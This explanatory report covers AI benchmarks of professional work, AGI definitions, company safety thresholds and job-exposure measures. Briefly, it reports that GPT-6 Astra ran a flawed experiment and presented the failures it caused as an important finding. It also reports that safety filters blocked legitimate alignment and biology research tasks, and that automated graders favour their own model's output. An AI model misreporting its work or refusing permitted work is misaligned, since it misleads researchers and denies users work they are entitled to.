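| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers devised | 2 hours for a person | Relevant files mixed with irrelevant ones | An AI model checks for required facts |
| GDPx | Tasks in 11 fields from 14 data suppliers | Up to 8 hours for the model | A simulated workplace to search | Pass or fail in some fields, graded scores in others |
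| Epoch Automation Reports | Regular work of Epoch AI's staff | Varies | Context it has to gather | The criteria Epoch AI applies to its staff |

### Wins, ties and losses on GDPval

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total pay, counting only those whose tasks are at least 60% digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and supplied a finished version of each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer from a price spreadsheet and international health standards. The writers estimated how long each task takes, and reviewers checked the estimates. Half the tasks take four hours or less, though a few very long ones raise the average.

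Published scores usually come from a public set of 220 tasks. At launch, each model did every task three times, and three professionals from the task's occupation compared each result with the human version without being told which was which. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, and each took more than an hour on average. The score is the win-plus-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work to be as good as or better than the professional's.

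Claude Opus 4.1 came first in September 2025, matching or beating experts in 47.6% of the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues originally described this as "just over half", then corrected it to "just under half" in a later version of the paper. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly below the ordinary version, so gaps of two or three points probably mean little.

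Counting ties with wins makes these figures look better than they are. If two professionals are equally good and graders call 20% of the pairs a tie, each wins 40% of the time and has a win-plus-tie rate of 60%. Parity is therefore 60% in this case, and Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% was further from parity than it seemed.

The number of ties also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting won 50% and tied 21%. Their win-plus-tie rates are 74% and 71%, three points apart. Counting each tie as half a win would widen the gap to 6.5 points, with scores of 67% and 60.5%.

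Some tasks have become easier with time. Over half of the tasks involve web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% assume a date that has since passed. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, but a model can now look up what happened.

### How far graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 70.8%, whereas two graders flipping coins would average 50%, so professionals often disagree about which version is better.

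Disagreement limits how high a score can go. Suppose there are no ties and each grader mistakenly picks the worse version with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two graders then agree with probability

(1 − *q*)² + *q*²

Agreement of 70.8% implies that *q* is about 18%. A model whose work was always better would then win only 82% of comparisons, and one whose work was always worse would win 18%. This calculation exaggerates the effect for very strong and very weak models, because graders make fewer mistakes when one version is clearly better. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the paper, won only 12.5%, which is below the calculated minimum of 18%. Still, when models score above 80%, it is hard to tell whether a higher score reflects better work or chance.

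Human grading is expensive, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with people 65.7% of the time, a little less often than people agreed with each other. It agreed with people less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, a cheaper version of GDPval in which Gemini 3 Pro compares different models' work. This ranks the models but can't show whether any of them matches a professional, because the comparisons include no human work.

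Automated grading seems more reliable when the grader only has to check specific criteria. In Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, experts in finance and law wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question, and the o4-mini model judged whether an answer met them. It agreed with experts 80.2% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other.

On the Remote Labor Index, however, automated judges have overrated AI work up to threefold. A judge can agree with people on most projects and still inflate the score this much if its errors all favor the AI and the true score is low. Suppose people would accept 5% of the projects, and an automated judge accepts all of those plus one in ten of the rest. It agrees with people on 90.5% of projects but reports a score of 14.5%, almost three times the correct figure.

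### Layout, blinding and bad mistakes

The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that GDPval's graders may reward neat layout even when the content is no better. It reports that when the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on presentations, while GPT-5 had 22% on plain text and 36% on spreadsheets. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work.

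An experiment with GPT-5 gives some support to The Decoder's explanation. OpenAI told the model to turn its finished files into images and check them for formatting errors. The share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions also asked for other checks, so better layout may not account for the whole gain. Clients care about layout, so graders can reasonably reward it, but this means a GDPval score reflects presentation as well as professional knowledge.

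The graders could sometimes guess which version came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Nobody has measured whether this helped or hurt the models.

Work that loses on GDPval can still be usable. OpenAI had other professionals review a sample of the tasks GPT-5 lost. They rated about 29% of the model's outputs as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, for example because a model insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. They thought 23% were better than the person's work, and the remaining 48% or so were acceptable but weaker.

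If those proportions hold for all of GPT-5's losses, about 82% of its work was usable, despite its 39% win rate, and nearly one deliverable in fifty would have been catastrophic. A firm that can catch such mistakes cheaply might find GPT-5 useful, but a hospital might reject a model with twice its win rate.

### Projects that a client had already bought

The tasks on the Remote Labor Index are more realistic in one respect, because clients had already paid for the work. The freelancers billed an average of $600 and reported an average of 29 hours per project, or about $21 an hour. Each had at least 2,000 hours of paid work on Upwork. One project, which took 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds from photographs, along with five animations of the earbuds' features.

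Graders judge, as a reasonable client would, whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Most projects involve design, video, audio or similar media, because the developers chose work that people can judge by looking or listening. The best system met this standard on 6 of the 240 projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 met it on about 38 (16%) in mid-2026.

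The earliest scores were probably too low. Models had one hour to do work that takes people days, and the test computers had little of the software the projects needed. One of the harnesses ran on Linux, which doesn't support popular programs such as Photoshop, so models had to use weaker substitutes. The developers later installed more software and gave models much more time. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% under the new conditions, so the harness can't have been the main reason for the low scores.

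### When the model has to find the information

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give a model everything it needs for the task, but employees often have to find out what matters first. OpenAI tested the effect of missing information by shortening GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

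APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, requires this kind of search in every task. Its simulated computers contain duplicate files, half-finished projects and material about unrelated clients. One task is to decide whether data exposed in a security breach counts as personal data under European law, when the files also include privacy laws from elsewhere. The tasks take people only about two hours, but the best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 30%.

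Brand and Burnham suspect that better software would raise that score. The harness gives models 79 tools, many of which only repackage standard programming functions that models can already use. Mercor also used AI models to help make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how far this moved the tasks from ordinary office work.

GDPx requires more searching. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes one of its finance tasks, in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million and the model has to find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files. GDPx covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. A model's overall score is the average across the fields over three attempts per task.

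Claude Opus 5.5 led the first results in November 2026 with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

Safety filters lowered some of these scores. When a filter blocks a request in cybersecurity, biology or alignment research, the model fails the task even if it could have done the work. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first.

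Filters can't explain why the scores are so low overall, though. Opus 5.5 scored zero in two of the eleven fields and averaged 14.7% in the other nine. Even if filters had reduced its scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment to zero, its average in the remaining six would be only 22%.

The fourteen firms that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies. They have access to specialists who can write realistic tasks, and Kan and colleagues argue that a task needs such expertise to be difficult for the right reasons. But these firms also benefit commercially from low scores, which suggest that AI companies need more data in their field. An AI company that has bought data from one of these firms could also have an advantage on similar tasks. SemiAnalysis accepted only suppliers whose work passed its quality checks the first time, but it would be better if someone without data to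 sell also checked a sample.

### Why one model gets 65% and 10%

GPT-6 Astra scored 65% in Epoch AI's Automation Reports and 9.6% on GDPx, in results published a week apart. Fable 5.1 scored 65% and 8.5% on the same two tests. Since the models were the same, the gap between the scores must come from the tests.

One reason is that Epoch AI gives a model credit for each criterion it meets. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the same work would have scored zero, because none of it was acceptable as submitted. Hong and colleagues also warn that the models may have met the easier criteria. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about those models. Work like this can meet many presentation criteria and still be useless to the researcher who asked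 for it.

The two tests also select tasks differently. Epoch AI uses work that its staff do regularly. SemiAnalysis set out to find tasks that current models solve less than 20% of the time, so its low scores partly reflect that choice, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam. The scores still show that difficult and valuable tasks remain in all eleven fields.

The differences between the three older tests are harder to attribute to a single cause. Task length helps explain why models did so much better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. Within GDPval, win rates are highest for tasks of up to two hours and fall steadily as tasks get longer. But length can't be the whole explanation, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three and models still scored much lower on it than on GDPval. The cluttered files and deliberately difficult tasks in APEX-Agents probably matter more.

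GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply the information needed for each task and have people compare the finished work. They differ mainly in that the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are longer and mostly need visual or audio work, while GDPval tasks mostly need research and writing. Models are generally weaker at visual and audio work, according to Brand and Burnham. Nobody has tested short design projects and long written ones under the same conditions, so it isn't clear how much length and medium each affect the results.

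Harness quality has a smaller effect where researchers have measured it. OpenAI's improved instructions raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by five points, and more reasoning effort added at most 6.1 points. On GDPx, the leading models ran in their developers' own software, such as Claude Code for Opus 5.5 and Codex for GPT-6 Astra, so an unfamiliar harness probably doesn't explain their low scores.

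### What a score of 100% would show

A score of 100% on GDPval would mean that graders never preferred the professional's version. No professional would achieve that score against an equally good colleague. Such a result would be strong evidence that a model can produce better documents than experienced people when someone has already defined the task and collected the files. Patwardhan and colleagues say the test excludes work that depends on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people.

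Even at 100%, checking time would limit the gain, as it does with the accountants' tax queries. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the average time per task when a professional has a model try it once, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough:

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

*M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the share of results that are good enough, and *H* is the time the professional needs without AI. On the public tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person, so *M* was about 4.5 minutes. The table uses the paper's results for GPT-4o and GPT-5. For higher scores, it uses the same formula with GPT-5's speed and the same review time.

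| Share of results good enough | Basis | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | GPT-4o | 0.87 times |
| 39.0% | GPT-5 | 1.12 times |
| 84.9% | GPT-5.5's win-plus-tie rate | About 2.3 times |
| 100% | Perfect score | About 3.6 times |

The professional breaks even at about 28%. Below that, reviewing bad work takes more time than the good work saves, while above it, review time soon becomes the main limit. The formula is somewhat pessimistic because people get faster at reviewing and can often repair a weak draft rather than start again, but it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that a reviewer misses. At 100%, a firm might stop reviewing every result, but it would first need evidence from its own work that this was safe.

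A score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would mean that, for every project, a reasonable client would be at least as happy with the AI's version as with the freelancer's. That is closer to full automation of a sale than anything GDPval measures. But the projects come with a complete brief, and freelancers often have to help the client write one. Brand and Burnham note that the index's name overstates its scope, since there are far more kinds of remote work than it includes. They make the same point about GDPval, which OpenAI named after gross domestic product (*Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*).

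A perfect score on APEX-Agents would show that a model can find the right facts in a cluttered set of files and use them correctly in banking, consulting and law. About 90% of the tasks ask for a written answer instead of a finished document. The benchmark draws on core activities, which made up 47% of the work reported in Mercor's survey of people in these professions. A model could therefore score 100% without being tested on the rest of the job.

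GDPx would be the most impressive of these tests to complete, because it combines long tasks, hidden information and difficult fields. It is deliberately unrepresentative of the economy, because Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models pay off quickly. They therefore left out government, real estate and insurance, and included two fields of AI research. A score of 100% would be little evidence that a model could do the work of an insurance office. Tamindir reports that SemiAnalysis plans to update the test every three to six months, so the tasks may change before any model completes them.

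Epoch AI's criteria have the most direct practical meaning, since 100% on a task means the institute could hand that task to AI. The criteria cover only one employer's tasks and standards. The average score may never get near 100%, because Hong and colleagues remove tasks that models have mastered, as they did with basic chart-making. If they keep doing so, the average could stay at 65% while Epoch AI automates more of its work, and the number of tasks removed would be a better measure of progress than the score.

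## Definitions that turn scores into levels such as "expert" or "AGI"

Whether a model counts as an "expert" or an "AGI" depends on how those words are defined, even if it gets a perfect score on a test of paid work. Researchers and companies have proposed several schemes, which differ in the abilities they count, the people they compare models with and how they combine the results. The same model can therefore reach a level under one scheme but not another.

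### Percentiles of skilled adults

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, *Position*, 2023) rates a system's performance by its rank among adults who have the relevant skill. On a test of written English, for example, the comparison group would include only fluent, literate adults.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
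| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system that reaches a level on one kind of task is "narrow" AI at that level. It counts as "general" only if it reaches that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as superhuman narrow AI. They rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI", because it was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level they consider closest to many earlier definitions of AGI.

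A model's percentile depends on the spread of human scores as well as their average. In the invented tax exam, the accountants averaged 70% and the model scored 80%. If the accountants' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the model beats 84% of them and is Competent. If the standard deviation is 7 points, it beats 92% and is an Expert. The percentile also depends on which people the model is compared with. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was Competent on the bar exam compared with first-time candidates but just missed that level compared with those who passed.

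The general levels are harder to apply because Morris and colleagues don't propose a benchmark or a pass mark. They define a level by performance on "most" tasks, but expect the eventual pass mark to be "a very high percentage". A system that matches the median skilled adult on 80 tasks out of 100 would be a Competent AGI if the pass mark were 51 tasks, but not if it were 90. Critics can more easily show that a system falls short, since they only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

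### Adding up ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and level of its mental abilities. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from decades of test results and that has shaped most major IQ tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

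GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics. It scored 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems, 6 for hearing and speech, and 3 for speed. It got 4 each for working memory, vision and retrieving what it knows. For storing new long-term memories it got nothing, because it couldn't retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. In the paper's order, the sum is

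9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57

GPT-4 scored 27. A simple sum lets strong abilities make up for weak ones, so excellent mathematics can hide a complete lack of memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that such a system isn't general and that the rule for combining scores should penalise imbalance. He uses a family of averages:

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

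Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak abilities count for more. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* nears 0, equals the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* falls without limit.

The table applies these rules to GPT-5's published scores. The last column shows the results if its memory storage score rises from 0 to 30% and nothing else changes, an improvement Fourati also simulated.

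| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% |

A change that adds 3 points to the ordinary average therefore adds 54 points to the geometric mean. Fourati's geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16%, partly because he used an earlier set of scores with a total of 58%, but mainly because he replaced the zero with one millionth to keep the mean from being zero. Replacing it with 1% would have given 39%, so we can learn little about GPT-5 from the 16%.

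His preferred measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He notes that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, 10% to 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for his measure, because percentages on unrelated tests have no common unit.

A system with full marks in every ability scores 100% under every rule, so the choice of rule affects only how close to AGI a system appears to be. Depending on the rule, GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI or nowhere near it, but it wasn't AGI under any of them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities.

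They also say that 100% represents a person who has mastered everything in the tests, so presumably many people with degrees would score lower. Anyone can grade a system by hand from the task descriptions, and two graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines how people justify claims about AGI, notes that the psychological theory is independent of AI but the choice of tests, weights and pass mark is not. It recommends that whoever makes those choices disclose them. It also finds the definition unclear on whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

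### Ten percentiles and no total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer scheme from Google DeepMind, which also has ten abilities but no total score. The abilities include attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). The researchers propose giving a system private tests of each ability and giving the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system would then get a percentile for each ability, relative to those adults.

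Levels of AGI compares models with skilled adults, who are much harder to beat on specialist subjects than adults in general. A model could know more chemistry than 95% of adults and still know less than the median chemist.

Few people score above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, though still well below half. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on every ability as matching at least half of the human sample, but such a system would be more evenly capable than most people.

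The March 2026 paper illustrates its profiles with hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate for the purpose, with large gaps in their coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They are working with academics on new tests.

### Valuable work and profit

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is closer to what governments and employers want to know than a memory test is, but "most" can be measured in different ways. If AI outperformed people at 60% of all work tasks, and those tasks earned 45% of all pay, it would meet the definition by number of tasks but not by pay. The charter also doesn't mention physical work. Because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, Morris and colleagues suspect that the company didn't mean to include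 it.

They also object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear market price, and that measuring economic value seems to require deploying the system. They would count a system's ability to do a job that the law reserves for people, whereas a measure based on actual earnings would not.

This problem is clearest in a definition based on profit. According to a 2024 TechCrunch report that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check a profit figure, which matters in a contract, but profit is a poor measure of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Profit may also disappear if a rival releases an equally good model and prices halve, even though the system is as capable as before.

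### Thresholds in company safety policies

In their safety policies, AI companies also set thresholds and say what safeguards they will apply to more capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for automated AI research. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed it, because the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers and had not dramatically accelerated the company's research. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the pace of development.

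That is a stricter condition than doubling the speed of individual researchers. Anthropic staff who used the earlier Opus 4.5 heavily gave a median estimate that it doubled their productivity. But if programming takes half of a project's time and AI halves that part, the project still takes 75% as long as before, so the pace rises by only a third. The pace can also double because a company buys more chips or hires more people. To attribute the change to AI, Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

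The evidence for these decisions has become less formal as models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, as many as 17% of a much larger staff might disagree, at the 95% confidence level. The respondents knew the work better than any outsider, but they were judging their employer's product.

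Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) says that the model "remains far from substituting" for the company's researchers. It also says that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this conclusion.

METR (2026) did some of that testing. It had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a version of the public contest to train a language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. It examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR was not paid. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. METR says it did not set out to check compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its work provides independent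 evidence about research ability, but Anthropic made the decision on the threshold itself.

Anthropic also compares models with people when assessing weapons risks. It treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, partly because the model's weaknesses limit how far it can substitute for scarce human expertise. This threshold is easier to test than the one for research speed, because specialists can examine the model's errors.

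OpenAI has named its levels of research automation after two jobs, research assistant and full researcher. Job titles are easy to understand, but they don't specify a task length or a success rate. In October 2026, the company's agents completed 35% of the four- to eight-hour tasks. An employer would be unlikely to keep an assistant with that record, but might be very pleased with software that had it.

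### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model (quoted in Live Science). The remark is a prediction about how people will later use the term and doesn't include a definition.

The most striking evidence was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which was 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. It beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call Astra AGI. ARC Prize had said when it released the benchmark that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. The benchmark's games are closed environments with fixed rules, so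 they can't show how a system copes with open-ended situations. The refusal is credible because ARC Prize would gain a lot of attention by announcing that its benchmark had detected the first AGI.

The ten-ability definition lets us quantify how little one benchmark can prove. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI puzzles under reasoning about new problems, where GPT-5 already scored 7 out of 10. Full marks for that whole ability would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 60%.

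Epoch AI's trial makes it hard to argue that Astra meets OpenAI's charter definition, because the model didn't match the institute's staff on their regular work, let alone outperform them. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis also found Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Those results weaken a claim of generality, though they don't rule out AGI.

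Gary Marcus also disputes that Astra is AGI. In 2022 he defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a person's. He proposed five tests, which Morris and colleagues list: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free 10,000-line program, and translating written mathematical proofs into symbolic form. The reliability requirement matters most for Astra, because a high average score on short games doesn't show how often a system makes serious mistakes in ordinary work.

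Marcus's tests have their own problems. Few programmers could write 10,000 lines without a bug. The kitchen test requires a robot, although *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote, deliberately leaves out physical abilities. Morris and colleagues think that failing some of his tests may show that a system isn't AGI, but that passing all five might not show that it is.

### Whether any threshold marks AGI

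The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a better definition won't solve this problem. People care about AGI because they expect it to have enormous effects, but a definition has to describe the system itself. The effects depend on how people adopt the system, so nobody can know them when it is released. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect. Until then, a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act.

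Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons. An explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and the consequences followed quickly. With AI, even the definition of success changes. When a system takes over a task, the task becomes cheaper and people turn to other work, so "most economically valuable work" no longer refers to the same tasks. They also distinguish capability from power. A system may be able to run a power station, but it controls one only if someone connects it.

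Morris and colleagues define their levels by what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. The best argument for this is that people need time to prepare before the effects are visible. Morris and colleagues expect serious job displacement at the Expert level and many of the most extreme dangers at the two levels above it. If offices take ten years to adopt a system that can do their work, a government that recognises the ability at the start has ten years to change its training programmes, much longer than if it waits for job losses.

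The reply is most convincing for effects that don't depend on wide adoption, because the slow spread of technology through the economy gives little protection against them. A single user could misuse a model that replaces scarce expertise in biological weapons, even if hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is still strong against a single AGI threshold, because people wouldn't learn what to prepare for when a model crossed it, as they would with a threshold for weapons expertise. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models, although it judged that the model couldn't help create novel weapons. It also set its cybersecurity filters more cautiously than usual while it works to reduce false alarms. If the company has overestimated the danger,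 the main drawback is that some customers will have harmless requests refused.

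## From tasks to jobs

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", so applying that definition requires a list of the work people do. For the US, researchers usually take the list from O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes 1,016 occupations through roughly 19,000 short task statements. It lists 17 tasks for software developers, including fixing errors in existing programs and working out what users need. O\*NET also has 2,087 "detailed work activities", which it links to many of the tasks, and the same activity can occur in several occupations.

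An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that raters think AI could do or speed up. A high score can mean that workers will get more done or that firms will need fewer workers.

### How researchers score exposure

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the rubric that later researchers have adapted. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. A task is directly exposed (E1) if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It is E2 if that would require extra software built on the model, and E0 if neither would help enough. People rated the work activities and some of the tasks, and GPT-4 rated all the tasks.

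The researchers combined the ratings in three ways. The example column shows an invented occupation with ten equally important tasks, two rated E1, four E2 and four E0.

| Measure | Formula | Example | Average task, human ratings | US workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| Beta | E1 + half of E2 | 40% | 31% | 19% |
| Zeta | E1 + E2 | 60% | 47% | 49% |

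The often repeated claim that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed is based on beta. The half weight in beta is a convention, and it can hide large differences between occupations. An occupation scores 50% if a model alone speeds up half its tasks and nothing helps with the rest, but also if a model alone speeds up none of its tasks and future software could speed up all of them.

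The ratings are weakest on what a plain chatbot can do. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks about whether a model alone was enough, but both put only about 15% of tasks in that group, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. They agreed on 82.1% of tasks about whether a task was exposed at all, with or without additional software, compared with about 50% by chance.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Their raters knew language models well but not most of the jobs. Barbers scored fairly high on exposure because the score ignores how important each task is to the job. The researchers also doubt that every job can be divided into tasks, and say that if not, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

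People who cite these numbers haven't always included the warnings. Cohere's *AI Future of Work Evidence Gap*, a critique from the AI company's research arm, says the International Monetary Fund and the European Parliament have cited the 80% figure. It objects that the scores depend on one model, use an American list of jobs and treat tasks as separate, and that these limitations compound each other. All three limitations apply when a ministry outside the US uses the scores today.

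### Tasks judged possible and tasks in use

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published an Economic Index that matches conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET tasks. The index records what people use AI for, rather than relying on raters' guesses. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found over 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai, but the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations. Workers in 49% of jobs could use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

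Later in 2026, Anthropic combined the two approaches in a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as possible and Claude's work-related traffic contains enough of it. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use where a person works with the model gets half. A job's coverage is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. If an employee spends 50% of the week on a task that Claude automates, 30% on one they do with Claude's help and 20% on one that never appears in the data, coverage is 50% + 15% + 0%, or 65%.

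In computer and mathematical occupations, the beta score is 94% but observed exposure is only 33%. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, and 30% of all workers have no coverage. Some tasks that look easy for a model are missing from the data. For example, the 2023 ratings treat authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks can all stop people from using a model for a task it could do.

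The 61-point gap makes AI use look lower than it is, however. Employees who used Claude for every task, but always interactively, would have a coverage of only 50%. Work they do with ChatGPT or Gemini doesn't count. On the other hand, the ratings of what is possible date from early 2023, and models have improved a lot since then, so AI can probably do more than the ratings indicate.

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to estimate exposure to current models more carefully. They had a language model play a worker, divide each task into steps and estimate how much time a chatbot would save on each step. They took the median of three runs per task. By this estimate, a chatbot would save at least a quarter of the time on at least half the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. With a rubric like the one from 2023, updated for newer models, the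 figure was 68.7%.

In one of their examples, the rubric gave a restaurant host who takes reservations a time saving of 80–100%, while the simulation gave 0–25% because a chatbot that isn't connected to the booking system can't do much. A restaurant whose booking software has a model built in might get close to the higher figure. The simulation is the better guide to how much time chatbots save, although a model's estimates of how long people take are less reliable than timing them.

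Of the 7,159 tasks on which the simulation predicted a saving of at least 25%, 79.4% had little or no recorded Claude use. This is weaker evidence of untapped potential than it seems. Wan and colleagues counted a task as used if it made up at least 0.0025% of Claude's work-related traffic. If that traffic were split equally among the nearly 19,000 tasks, each would get about 0.005%. A task in a rare occupation could therefore miss the cut-off even if everyone in that occupation used Claude for it.

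### How much of the world of work benchmarks cover

Exposure scores cover every occupation but rest on judgements, while benchmarks test real performance on a small part of the economy. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured how small that part is by using a language model to match tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks to O\*NET's categories. Human annotators largely agreed with a sample of the matches.

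Together the benchmarks covered 56.5% of work domains, or 13 of O\*NET's 23 job families. GDPval and GAIA, a test of general research questions, each covered 11 families (47.8%), the most of any single benchmark. Coverage of skills was higher, at 85.4% for all the benchmarks together and 58.5% for GDPval, because skills such as finding information occur in nearly every job.

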